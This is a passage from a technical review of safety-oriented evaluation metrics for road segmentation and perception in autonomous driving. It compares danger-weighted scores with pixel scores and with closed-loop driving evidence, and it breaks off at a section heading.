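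| 30 m | 66.7 | 75.9 | 88.9 | 97.0 |
| 40 m | 0.0 | 47.4 | 82.8 | 97.0 |

The baseline's lead at 20 metres amounts to about one of the 96 test images. Most of the roads were straight, so driving straight ahead along an average lane usually worked for that distance. SPRAY was clearly better at 30 metres. The baseline scored zero at 40 metres because its corridor ended at about 39 metres, so the 30-metre result is the fairer comparison.

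SPRAY's results show that a score based on share of area can still miss failures. At 40 metres, its precision was 97%, but more than half of its corridors had already left the lane or stopped short. Precision drops only slightly when a corridor drifts out of the lane in its last few metres, because little of its area is outside, and it doesn't drop at all when a corridor stops early.

The test is designed to tolerate boundary errors. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a centred corridor leaves 65 centimetres on each side, so a blurred lane edge need not cause a miss. Fritsch and colleagues considered this sufficient for city traffic but expected lane keeping at motorway speeds to need a more exact lane shape. The test also does not check for obstacles. If a box lies in the lane and the annotators' lane label runs beneath it, a corridor straight through the box counts as a hit.

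SPRAY, which predates today's networks, has an F-measure of 88.1% for the whole road on marked two-way roads, and the best method on the benchmark's current page, KITTI's *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*, reaches 97.3%. A 2019 method already reached 97.05%, so the scores have hardly moved since. On a road 8 metres wide, a method would score 97.3% if it placed both edges 22 centimetres too far out along their whole length. The same score could equally come from near-perfect edges and a few large mistakes. Some of the remaining error may be in the labels, which the organisers revised in 2015 to make them more accurate.

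### What a view from above does not repair

Bird's-eye scoring corrects how much each square metre counts, but the projection introduces other errors. KITTI-ROAD projects an image-based prediction and its label onto the same plane. If the plane is wrong because the road curves over a crest, both shift together and the score stays the same, but a car using that plane would put the road edge in the wrong place. *CHARM3R* describes dividing the road into flat pieces with different slopes but did not test this, on the grounds that flat ground is a reasonable assumption for most driving within some distance.

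Height causes a similar problem, even on a level road. If the camera is at height h, a point at height k above the road projects onto the ground at h / (h − k) times its true distance. From a camera 1.2 metres up, the top of a 12-centimetre kerb is placed 11% too far away. If the kerb stands 3 metres to the side and the network labels its vertical face as road, the road edge moves outwards by 33 centimetres at every distance, even at 50 metres, where the face is only about 5 pixel rows high.

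Lorries pose the reverse problem, because the tail can extend well behind the rear tyres. A contact line drawn at the tyres is then a correct label, but it overstates the distance to the back of the lorry. Stein and colleagues avoided this by measuring to the line on the road directly below the back of the vehicle.

A camera also cannot see road behind a building or a lorry. According to Casapietra's thesis, *Spatial Road Representation for Driving in Complex Scenes*, such obstructions in cities often prevent direct detection from reaching far enough ahead to plan a smooth path. To obtain complete labels, he merged the road areas that people had marked in many frames along the same drive. His system then inferred hidden road from the movements of other vehicles. For example, a car emerging from the left suggests that there is probably a road there. This problem is rare in KITTI-ROAD because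 its traffic is light.

*CycleBEV* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) names occlusion and ambiguous depth as the two unsolved difficulties in turning camera images into a bird's-eye view. The paper tests four networks on nuScenes, whose labels come from a detailed map flattened onto the ground around the car. The map includes road that the cameras cannot see, so the networks have to guess part of the answer. IoU for the drivable area ranged from 67.6% to 79.5% across the four networks, with and without the paper's new training method.

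The test area is 100 by 100 metres, divided into cells half a metre wide, so the grid alone can misplace a kerb by up to a quarter of a metre. The large area also shifts the bias in the other direction, towards distant ground, because the 20 by 20 metres around the car, where an error leaves the least time to react, make up only 4% of the cells. *KD360-VoxelBEV* (2025) therefore reports IoU separately for squares 100, 50 and 20 metres wide.

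Some recent papers still score the drivable area in the image. *AURASeg* (2025) adds Boundary IoU and a boundary F-measure to the usual region scores, while *AurigaNet* (2026) uses plain IoU. *GraphBEV++* (2026) uses NAVSIM, a benchmark for systems that output a path. Its planning score covers whether the vehicle stays within the drivable area, along with collisions, time to collision, comfort and progress, so a misplaced kerb lowers the score only if it changes the path.

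## Scores that weigh errors by the danger they pose

A score can account for danger without simulating a drive. It can still compare labels but ignore errors that are probably harmless, or give more weight to errors that hide a person or lie close to the car. Researchers have to decide which errors are harmless and how much the others count, and they have done so in very different ways.

### Ignoring errors that seem harmless

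In their 2021 paper on safety metrics, Cheng and colleagues rate each image as safe or unsafe. (A different Cheng led the team behind Boundary IoU.) They start from three principles. A tiny cluster of wrong pixels is harmless because it covers so little of the real world. Wrong pixels along an object's border are harmless if the planner's safety margin covers them. Errors are more dangerous if they are packed together or lie where the car is about to drive.

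The calculation starts with a map of all wrong pixels and removes those outside a critical region. In the paper's test, this region was a rectangle at the bottom centre of the image, covering 70% of the image's height and 60% of its width. The calculation then ignores any wrong pixel that lies on a class boundary in the true labels if its predicted class occurs among the eight pixels around it. Finally, a square window slides over the remaining errors. If at least half of the pixels in any window are wrong (a threshold of 0.5), the image counts as unsafe. The smallest window is k = 20 pixels wide.

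Larger windows need checking too, because they can contain a higher share of errors than any smaller one. In the paper's example, no 2 by 2 window has more than one wrong pixel (25%), but a 3 by 3 window has four (44%). Trying every size would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues rule out most sizes by counting wrong pixels. If an image has 10,000 wrong pixels, no window 142 or more pixels wide can be half wrong, since 10,000/142² is just under 0.5, so the search starts at 141 pixels. If the worst window of that size contains 1,000 wrong pixels, the same calculation rules out widths of 45 pixels or more, and the search moves to 44 pixels.

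These rules rank the misplaced kerb and the missed box compared earlier in the opposite order from pixel accuracy and IoU. Drawing the kerb 5 pixels too far out leaves an error strip 4 pixels wide after the edge rule is applied. The strip fills at most about a fifth of a 20-pixel window, so the image counts as safe. The missed box, at 30 by 30 pixels, fills such a window completely, so that image counts as unsafe.

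Cheng and colleagues demonstrated the method on two hand-picked images, segmented by a small network they had trained on Cityscapes. The method rated the image with a pixel accuracy of about 86% unsafe and the one with about 84% safe. This shows that the two scores can disagree, but not how often they do. The team did not test whether a car using the labels of the "unsafe" image would have planned a dangerous path. Both accuracies are far below the 96% that stronger networks reach on Cityscapes, so it is unclear how many of those networks' images the rules would reject.

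### What these rules let through

The edge rule forgives errors measured in pixels, but the planner has to cover them with a margin measured in metres. Cheng and colleagues argue that a single pixel hardly matters. In their example, an object 10 metres tall would fill all 1,080 rows of the camera image at a distance of 50 metres, so one pixel covers 0.93 centimetres. That figure holds for a surface facing the camera, such as the back of a lorry. Along the ground at the same distance, the projection formula gives about 31 centimetres per pixel if the camera is 1.5 metres high.

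The edge rule removes only errors within about one pixel of a boundary, but the sliding window allows much larger ones. Suppose a network draws the contact line of a car 10 rows too high. The edge rule deletes one row of errors, and the other nine fill 45% of a 20-pixel window, so the image still counts as safe. With the Cityscapes camera of the previous section, that error makes a car 50 metres away appear to be at 61 metres. For a car 20 metres away, the same error adds 1.6 metres to the apparent distance.

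Errors on thin objects can also go uncounted. After the edge rule removes a column of pixels on either side, a missed pole narrower than 12 pixels cannot fill half a window. A pole 10 centimetres wide is about 11 pixels wide at 20 metres, so the network could miss it entirely and the image would still be scored as "safe". Cheng and colleagues suggest windows of other shapes for thin objects, for example four times as long in one direction as in the other.

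The critical region is fixed in the image and does not turn with the road. At 10 metres, 60% of the Cityscapes camera's image width covers only about 2.7 metres to either side. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side would be outside the region, so if the network missed them, the calculation would delete the error. A car at 20 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to cover the 10 metres, long enough for the pedestrian to walk into its path.

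### Weighting the errors inside IoU

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?* (2023), keep the IoU formula but multiply each wrong pixel i by a weight w(i):

IoU_w = Σ TP(i) / Σ [TP(i) + w(i) × (FP(i) + FN(i))]

The score weights only errors, because correct pixels pose no risk. If a class has 80 correct pixels and 20 wrong ones, its ordinary IoU is 80%. Its weighted IoU is 50% if each error has a weight of 4, and 89% if each has a weight of 0.5.

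The weight combines N criteria:

w(i) = (1/N) × Σₙ λₙ × ωₙ(i)

Each ωₙ lies between 0 and 2, and λₙ sets how much that criterion counts. The λ values average 2, so a pixel with the neutral value of 0.5 on every criterion has a weight of exactly 1. Breitenstein and colleagues use five criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the weight |
|---|---|
| Crowdedness | Many pedestrians and riders nearby in the image |
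| Confidence | A low softmax value for the predicted class |
| Location | A predicted class that rarely occurs at that place in the image |
| Time to collision | A short distance to the car |
| Class cost | A confusion that could lead to severe injuries |

The class costs come from the money lost in accidents, from property damage to deaths. Labelling a pedestrian as drivable ground has the highest cost, followed by labelling a vehicle that way. The calculation assumes that the car always drives at 50 km/h, so "time to collision" is a rescaled distance. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the critical distance is up to 60 metres.

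Breitenstein and colleagues designed the score to find corner cases, unusual situations that networks handle badly, and some of its criteria suit that purpose better than they suit measuring safety. If a network labels a pedestrian as road with a softmax value close to 1, the confidence criterion lowers the weight of the error. With equal λ values, the reduction is 0.2, while the class cost can add as much as 0.6. A high-confidence error is arguably worse than a low-confidence one, since later software is less likely to flag it. The confidence and location criteria also depend on the network's own output, so two networks that make the same mistake can receive different penalties.

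Across the full Cityscapes validation set, the weights hardly changed the score. The network OCRNet had an mIoU of 80.23% and a weighted mIoU of 80.35%. On a small set of images that the team had picked as corner cases, the weights lowered the score from 74.12% to 72.33%. For physical corner cases, such as overexposed images, they raised it from 78.3% to 79.1%.

In another test, the team replaced part of a pedestrian in the network's output with road, which made the person seem farther away. The image's mIoU was 60.7%, close to the average of 61.5% for single images, but its weighted mIoU was 56.0%. The paper does not give the weighted score of the unaltered output, so it's not clear how much of the gap between the two scores the altered pedestrian caused.

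*SkyShield* (2026), a paper on drones, applies a similar idea to three-dimensional maps. It weights errors by how soon the drone could reach them, up to a factor of three, and assumes the drone might fly in any direction at 5 metres per second or more. It uses no class weights.

### Penalties based on a tree of classes

Safe mIoU uses class weights but no distances. Shaik and colleagues introduced it with IDD-AW, their dataset of Indian roads in bad weather, whose 30 classes form a tree with four levels. The distance d between two classes is half the length of the path that connects them in the tree. Truck and bus are 1 apart, while pavement and motorcycle are 3 apart. If G_c is the set of pixels that truly belong to class c, and P_s is the set that the network labelled as class s, then

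Safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σₛ [d(c, s)/4] × |G_c ∩ P_s| / |G_c ∪ P_c|

For classes marked as important, the sum includes every wrong class. For the others, it includes only pixels that the network assigned to an important class. Safe mIoU is the mean over all classes and ranges from −1 to 1.

In the 24-pixel scene of the first section, the missed pedestrian had an IoU of 0%. If pedestrian and road are 3 apart in the tree, the safe IoU is −75%. If the pedestrian had been mistaken for a more similar class, the safe IoU would be higher, but the ordinary IoU would still be 0%.

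Shaik and colleagues tested InternImage, a network trained on IDD-AW. Its mIoU was 64%, and its Safe mIoU was 60% when only vehicles and living things counted as important. Adding roadside objects to the important classes lowered the Safe mIoU to 51%. The pavement class fell from 48% to 16%, persons from 76% to 64%, and bicycles from 5% to −22%.

Distance in a tree of classes only roughly reflects danger. Labelling a motorcycle as pavement removes a real obstacle from the scene, while labelling pavement as a motorcycle adds a false one, but both errors have a distance of 3. A missed pixel also gets the same penalty whether the motorcycle is 5 or 100 metres away.

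*ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, Nagar and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that ranked entries from eight teams by Safe mIoU. The entry with the highest mIoU (68.54%) came second. The winner had an mIoU of 68.32% but led on Safe mIoU by 64.73% to 63.52%. The winner also led, by 55.07% to 52.08%, on a second version of Safe mIoU that uses a different set of important classes. The results table appears to have the headings for the two versions swapped, since the baseline's results match those in the IDD-AW paper only if the headings are switched, but the ranking is the same either way.

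### Counting pedestrians within braking distance

A score can also filter errors by distance. In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) count missed pedestrians and record where each one stood. For every pedestrian, they compute the adjusted IoU that SegmentMeIfYouCan uses for obstacles, which does not penalise a prediction for covering two neighbouring people. They then use the depth of each pixel to locate the pedestrian on the ground.

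Three nested zones show how urgent a miss is for a car driving at up to 50 km/h. The smallest reaches 12.5 metres ahead, the distance for emergency braking. The next reaches 25 metres, for normal braking, and the largest reaches 50 metres. These distances exclude reaction time. One second of delay at 50 km/h would add almost 14 metres, which is longer than the smallest zone.

Brüggemann and colleagues ran a strong Cityscapes network on 50 computer-generated street scenes containing 893 pedestrians:

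| | All pedestrians | Within the 50 m zone | Within the 25 m zone | Within the 12.5 m zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 893 | 305 | 95 | 32 |
| Missed completely | 244 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted IoU of 50% or less | 659 | 125 | 12 | 3 |

The network missed 27% of all pedestrians but only 5% of those in the largest zone. A count that ignores distance would greatly overstate the immediate danger, because most of the missed people were far away and the car would have had many more frames in which to detect them. But the network missed one pedestrian in the smallest zone, where the car could no longer stop in time and would have to steer around the person.

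The test covers single images, so it does not show whether the network missed the same person again in the next frame. It also does not account for where the car and the pedestrians were heading. Brüggemann and colleagues describe their zones as placeholders until further research produces better ones.

### Scoring lanes and objects in metres

In *LSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) measure lane detection errors in metres instead of pixels. Their lane safety metric compares the detected lane with a ground-truth map and returns a score between 0 and 1, taking into account the car's width, speed and braking power, and what lies beside the lane.

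The first part of the calculation asks whether the car can see far enough to stop. The required distance is

d_long = 1.1 × (v₀ × t + v₀² / 2a)

where v₀ is the car's speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. The factor of 1.1 adds a reserve of 10%. If the car detects both lane borders over this distance, this part of the score is 1. If not, the calculation finds how fast the car would still be travelling at the end of the detected lane. The higher that speed, the lower the score.

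The sideways part compares the centre of the detected lane with the true centre. The tolerance is half the difference between the lane's width and the car's width. Errors of up to 80% of the tolerance keep the score between 0.8 and 1. German road-design rules allow 0.70 metres of sideways movement on urban roads, so an offset of 56 centimetres would still count as safe. For larger errors, the score depends on what the car would drift into. If that is a pavement or a cycle lane, an impact speed above 11.1 metres per second (40 km/h) gives a score of 0. For a vehicle lane, the limit is 16.7 metres per second. The final score is the lower of the two parts, so a long view cannot make up for a lane that leads onto the pavement.

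Gamerdinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with constructed cases:

| Case | Precision | Recall | LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, left border detected for only 30 m | about 100% | about 75% | 0 |
| 50 km/h, right border wrong for 10 m, leading onto a pavement | about 83% | about 100% | 0 |
| 50 km/h, both borders misplaced, centre of the lane almost right | about 0% | about 0% | 0.95 |

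Precision and recall are so low in the last case because a detected border point counts as correct only if it is within 10 centimetres of the true border. A car that follows the centre of the lane would be fine. But if both detected borders are too far out, a planner that steers the car towards one of them to pass a cyclist could take it out of the lane. LSM would not reflect this danger because it is based on the assumption that the car stays in the middle.

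The team then tested two lane detectors, UFLD and LaneATT, in the driving simulator CARLA. In one motorway scenario, UFLD had a precision of only 42% but an average LSM of 0.93. Its borders were about 30 centimetres off, which is harmless on a wide motorway lane. In a rural scenario, LaneATT had a recall of 77% but an average LSM of 0.13. The ordinary scores overstated the danger in the motorway scenario and understated it in the rural one. Many of the low LSM averages come from frames with no detected lane, which score 0 even though a real car could keep using the lane from the previous frame.

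A lane score says nothing about a pedestrian in the lane. In Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, the team therefore combined LSM with a score for missed objects. Each object has a criticality and a severity, and their product is its weight. Criticality rises as the time to a collision shrinks:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The criticality C is 0.99 at 1 second and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Further terms cover near misses and vehicles behind the car. A pedestrian within about 5 to 6 metres always has a criticality of 1, because people can change direction abruptly.

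Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For pedestrians, it depends on the car's speed and the person's age, since older people are more likely to be badly hurt. By the paper's formulas, missing an 80-year-old at 50 km/h has a severity of 0.74, compared with 0.56 for a 20-year-old at the same speed.

When EPSM combines the objects, it gives the worst case 16 times the weight of an ordinary one and the second worst four times the weight. It then merges the object score with the lane score using a power mean with an exponent of 5. If one score is 1 and the other is 0, the result is 0.13, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. Finally, EPSM makes small corrections for how the errors interact, such as a penalty if the detected lane runs off course and contains a missed object.

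The team added artificial detection errors to 159 simulated scenarios that each end in a collision. The average F1 score for objects was 0.974, but the average EPSM was 0.552. In one scenario, the car never detected a vehicle approaching from the left. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the vehicle came closer, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Since all the scenarios contain a collision, the gap between F1 and EPSM would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic. The detectors were statistical models, so the results do not describe any real system.

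### What the scores need to know

The more a score says about danger, the more information it needs:

| Score | Distance | Speed | Path | Chosen by its designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe rating (Cheng and colleagues) | One assumed distance | Not used | Fixed region of the image | Region, window size, threshold |
| Relevance-weighted IoU | Depth of every pixel | Assumed to be 50 km/h | Not used | Criteria, their importance, class costs |
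| Safe mIoU | Not used | Not used | Not used | Class tree, important classes |
| Pedestrian zones (Brüggemann and colleagues) | Depth of every pedestrian | Assumed to be at most 50 km/h | Not used | Zone lengths, threshold for a miss |
| LSM | Lane borders and a true map | The car's speed | Centre of the detected lane | 80% limit, severity levels |
| EPSM | Lanes and objects | Speeds of all road users | Centre of the detected lane, movements of road users | As for LSM, plus factors of 16 and 4, exponent of 5 |

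Safe mIoU works on any dataset whose classes form a tree. Relevance-weighted IoU needs depth data, which Cityscapes provides. LSM needs much more data, including an accurate map and the car's speed. Common lane datasets lack these, so Gamerdinger and colleagues used a simulator.

None of these scores uses the path the planner has chosen. Planner-based evaluation accounts for that path by feeding the errors to a planner.

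### Who chooses the weights

Choosing weights is a matter of judgment, and a developer could pick the ones that make its own network look best. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, presented by Volk and colleagues in 2020, describes a forerunner of LSM whose final score is a weighted sum of two parts, with weights that users can set freely. If the parts are 0.9 and 0.3, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of 0.78, which the paper classes as "very good", while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.36, which it classes as "bad".

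Honest designers also choose different values. For a car at 50 km/h, the critical distance is about 16 metres in LSM and up to 60 metres in Breitenstein and colleagues' work, mainly because LSM uses a very short delay before braking and they use 2.5 seconds. Breitenstein and colleagues also acknowledge that there are no generally accepted class costs. Developers can also train for a score once it is public. Some entries in the Safe mIoU competition used a training loss based on the score, which is useful only to the extent that the class tree reflects real danger.

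The usual reply is that equal weights are a judgment too. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, showed this for the step that picks a pixel's label. If c(k′, k) is the cost of predicting class k′ when the truth is k, the label with the lowest expected cost is the one that minimises

Σₖ c(k′, k) × p(k)

where p(k) is the softmax value of class k. If all mistakes cost the same, this rule is just argmax. Take the pixel from the first section with values of 0.71 for road, 0.26 for pavement and 0.035 for pedestrian. Argmax picks road. If missing a pedestrian costs more than about 20 times as much as any other mistake, the rule picks pedestrian instead.

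Chan and colleagues applied three sets of costs to the same network on Cityscapes. They called equal costs "robotistic". Their "altruistic" costs put pedestrians and other road users first, and their "egoistic" costs put the car's passenger first. These are the results for pedestrians in the part of the image where road is the most common class:

| Costs | Pedestrian pixels found (recall) | Pedestrian labels that were correct (precision) |
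|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% |

With the altruistic costs, the network misses almost no pedestrian pixels, but more than half of its pedestrian labels are wrong. Chan and colleagues chose the costs ad hoc and recommend none of the three. A later survey, *What should AI see?* (2022), found that people assigned clearly unequal costs to such confusions.

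No score is neutral, but that does not make any particular set of weights correct. Equal weights have the practical advantage that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Designers of weighted scores could get much of the same protection by fixing the weights before the test and also publishing the unweighted score.

Weights can also be checked against what happens on the road or in a simulator. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several scores with the collision rate of a simulated car. One was a new safety score that penalises a detector for placing an obstacle too far away or leaving part of it uncovered. It applies to three-dimensional boxes around objects, not to segmentation. The correlation with collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision, a standard detection score, and 0.81 for both the broader nuScenes detection score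 and the new safety score. The average of the nuScenes and safety scores had a correlation of 0.93. On this evidence, a safety score is most useful alongside an ordinary accuracy score.

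## What driving tests and incidents show about edge errors

In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, a network's output controls the car, so a small steering error changes the next camera image and can grow. In an offline test, researchers compare the output with a recording, so a mistake doesn't affect later images. None of the experiments below varies only the accuracy of a segmented road edge, so their evidence about edges is partly indirect.

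### Offline scores and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator from camera images. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then counted how many of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town in the rain. Among the better half of the results, the correlation between squared steering error and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39 (1 would be perfect). Adding disturbances to the steering in the recordings raised it to 0.54, and adding two side-facing cameras brought it to 0.77. Both changes supply views like those from a car that has drifted off course, which recordings of good driving rarely contain.

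Two of the networks had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One large error in a turn hardly changes an average over hours of driving, just as a short stretch of misplaced kerb hardly changes an IoU. Codevilla and colleagues also expected errors that persist in one direction to do more damage than errors that fluctuate, but adding up the errors over successive frames did not improve the correlation.

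Later, more demanding tests found weaker correlations between offline scores and driving performance. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran 82 variants of a driving network on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The two offline scores that had correlated best with single-camera driving in 2018, at about 0.65, now had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56. Part of the drop may come from the stricter measure of driving. Weighting each error by the network's own uncertainty gave a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier score. The team made many of the variants by randomly switching off 10–30% of a network's units, and these may not fail in the same way as ordinary networks.

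The training data that gives the best offline score may not be the best for closed-loop driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, a 2026 paper, tested the planner DiffusionDrive, which collided in 37.5% of closed-loop test runs. With one set of extra training scenes, the planner had its best offline collision rate, but its closed-loop rate was 38.8%. Another set, built around the planner's weaknesses, gave a worse offline result but cut the closed-loop rate to 19.2%.

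All three studies scored steering or planned paths. Segmentation scores measure driving less directly, because a planner still has to turn the labels into a path. There is little reason to expect them to predict crashes better than steering or path scores do.

### Driving with coarse labels

In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Behl, Chitta and colleagues tested whether a car needs precise outlines. One network segmented the camera image, and a second steered and braked in CARLA using only the segmented image, the car's speed and a navigation command.

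Behl and colleagues compared two versions of a driving system, each trained on 1,600 labelled images with six classes. One learned from pixel-exact outlines, which would take people an estimated 800 hours to draw. The other used rectangles for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, which cut the estimated labelling time to 50 hours but introduced a labelling error of roughly 32 pixels. Averaged over five training runs, the version with rectangles completed 58% of its trips, about the same share as the pixel-exact version, and it did better in traffic. Behl and colleagues suggest that rectangles are easier for the driving network to learn from. A network trained on 6,400 finely labelled images with 14 classes, which would take an estimated 7,500 hours to label, completed 50% of its trips.

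This is good evidence that a car can drive with blurred outlines of other road users, but much weaker evidence about kerbs, because both versions still used pixel-by-pixel segmentation for the road and its lane markings. The benchmark also counted only collisions and missed time limits as failures, so a car that cut a corner over the pavement without hitting anything could still succeed.

In another experiment, they gave the driving network perfect labels from the simulator, then relabelled the lane markings as road. Overall success fell from 67% to 29%, although lane markings fill only a small part of an image. A third of the trips failed even with perfect labels, so those failures came from the driving network and not from segmentation.

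Precise labels can also help as an intermediate step. *SAM* (2019) built a similar two-stage system and found that predicting detailed masks and then coarsening them worked better than predicting coarse masks directly.

### Measuring how an error changes the plan

Planner-based evaluation feeds perception errors into a planner and measures how much the plan changes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network on recorded drives to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds. Its output is a probability for each cell of a map. They ran it once with the true objects around the car and once with the detected ones, and added up the differences over the time steps t:

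PKL = Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) × ln[pₜ(x) / qₜ(x)]

Here pₜ(x) is the probability of being in cell x given the true objects, and qₜ(x) is the probability given the detected ones. If detection is perfect, PKL is zero.

Suppose the planner has only two options and, given the true objects, assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. If a phantom car in the lane reverses these probabilities, that time step adds 1.76 to the score. If a phantom in a car park changes them only to 88% and 12%, it adds 0.002. A count of false detections would rise by one in both cases.

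Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes detection score, and 79% of the 730 answers matched PKL. The answers are opinions about danger, and the workers' comments suggest that some did not fully understand the task.

The method could score a misplaced kerb if someone gave it a predicted road edge, but Philion and colleagues gave their planner pavements, crossings and car parks from a true map, so only the detected objects contained errors. The method would also be too coarse to measure errors of a few decimetres well, since the planner's cells are 30 centimetres wide and its most likely position was on average 1.27 metres from where the car really went. Another planner might give different results, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns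 that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

### Leaving the road by a few decimetres

The most direct evidence that road edges matter comes from a 2026 competition. In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) studied a planner that used cameras and no prepared map. The planner drove for five seconds at a time in a simulator that rendered images from recorded drives, and it made a new plan every half second. A scene scored zero if the planner left the road or caused a collision.

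Most of the zeros came from leaving the road. With some basic safeguards added, in 23 of the 29 zeros in one set of 1,198 scenes, the planned path led over the road edge. The car usually crossed the edge by a few decimetres, at places where the planner's bird's-eye view still showed road. One safeguard moved paths away from cells labelled as off-road, but it acted in only 27 of 113 such exits. This kind of check is of little use if the predicted map puts the edge in the wrong place.

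Shu and colleagues then trained a second network component to plan paths from the same image features. Training penalised each planned position by

max(0, 0.15 − d)

where d is the distance in metres from the vehicle's outline to the mapped road edge. A path that stays 20 centimetres inside the edge has no penalty, one that stays 5 centimetres inside has a penalty of 0.10, and one that crosses the edge has a larger one. The true map served only as a training label, so the car did not need it while driving.

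In the 2,618 scenes where the new component made at least half of the plans, exits from the road fell from 101 to 42. The median sideways shift was 11 centimetres. Across all 7,521 scenes in the experiment, exits fell from 146 to 82 and at-fault collisions from 20 to 18.

An error too small to show in most pixel scores can therefore determine whether a car stays on the road. But Shu and colleagues greatly reduced how often the car left the road without changing the predicted map, so the map's pixel score on any fixed set of images would have stayed the same.

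Some of the exits may have been harmless. Of the 69 exits that remained with an early version, 11 were on the human driver's path and another 32 were within 0.7 metres of it. The human may have driven over a flat verge, or the mapped edge may have been inexact. The simulator scored both a harmless touch of the verge and a drop into a ditch as zero.

Moving away from the edge can also cause collisions. In 1,198 scenes, an earlier version of the system with no restrictions on its use raised at-fault collisions from 5 to 9. The final system therefore briefly switches back to the original path after a vehicle comes close. On the competition's 1,000 hidden test scenes, it drove 2.28 kilometres per incident, compared with 0.83 for the original planner. On the team's validation scenes, 38 of the 45 scenes that still had an incident involved leaving the road.

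A map that the car can use while driving also prevents it from leaving the drivable area in many cases. *DriveSafer* (2026) describes a planner that looks for another path when its first choice would leave the mapped area. On the NAVSIM benchmark, where other road users do not react to the car, this planner left the drivable area in 154 cases, compared with 448 for DiffusionDrive. Part of the reduction came from training with safety penalties.

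Better perception helps only if the planner uses it. *SafeDrive* (2026) tested two planners on NAVSIM, each with different perception networks. The stronger network led to a large gain for the planner that checks paths in detail against the predicted scene, but only a limited gain for DiffusionDrive. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) cautions that a better bird's-eye view does not guarantee fewer collisions for every planner.

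### Why most edge errors do no harm

On an ordinary road, a car has room for small boundary errors. In a 3.5-metre lane, an 11-centimetre error uses up only about 15% of the space on one side of a centred car 2 metres wide. Most errors also concern places the car will not go. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimated how hard the car would have to brake because of each object-detection error, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the chosen danger thresholds. The study did not cover road edges, but an error about a kerb on the far side of the road is probably just as irrelevant to the car's path.

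A car's camera also captures the same edge in many frames. If the sideways error in each frame has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the errors are independent, averaging ten frames reduces the standard deviation to about 6 centimetres.

Planners can tolerate some random error even without such averaging. *REINS* (2026) presents a planner that keeps margins and checks several future steps before acting. In simulated motorway driving, its collision rate rose from 5.7% to 8.1% under the strongest random measurement noise. The rate for Plan-R1, a competing planner, rose from 12.8% to 19.9%. Dropping 5% of the frames raised the rates less, to 6.9% and 16.5%. The tests did not include errors in the map.

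LiDAR and prepared maps also protect against edge errors, since neither depends on the edge standing out in the camera image. The planner that Shu and colleagues tested had neither, so it probably left the road more often than a robotaxi with both would.

### Where these protections fail

Averaging works poorly if every frame contains the same error. If each pair of frames has a correlation ρ between their errors, the standard deviation of the average over n frames is

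σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the edge error in each frame has a standard deviation of σ = 20 centimetres and the errors in any two frames have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging n = 10 frames reduces the standard deviation to about 15 centimetres. Averaging more frames cannot reduce it below about 14. Shadows, grass over a kerb and a tilted camera can all cause errors that last for many frames, and averaging does not reduce a constant offset at all.

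Brief errors can matter too if the planner reacts before later frames correct them. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) gives an example in which the predicted road boundary to the right of a vehicle ahead flickered. The planner treated the gap as free road and steered right to overtake. In an example from *AMap* (2025), a system left out a ramp ahead of the car entirely, rather than slightly misplacing its edge, and planned a dangerous path straight on.

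In a narrow passage, the safety margin may be smaller than the boundary error. If a gap is 2.2 metres wide and the network draws both edges 20 centimetres too far out, the gap appears to be 2.6 metres wide. A car 2 metres wide then seems to have 30 centimetres of clearance on each side but has only 10.

LiDAR offers less protection at drops and low kerbs. A wall returns laser points above the ground, but the edge of a ditch may not. A kerb a few centimetres high can be hard to distinguish from measurement noise or a bump in the road. A system that removes ground points before it looks for obstacles could also remove the kerb.

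The danger also depends on where the car is driving. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculated the effect of perception failures that occur with the same probability in different places. Failures on open road reduced safety more than failures at junctions when speeds were high, but the reverse was true at low speed. The model does not distinguish a misplaced edge from a missed object.

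### What recall files say went wrong

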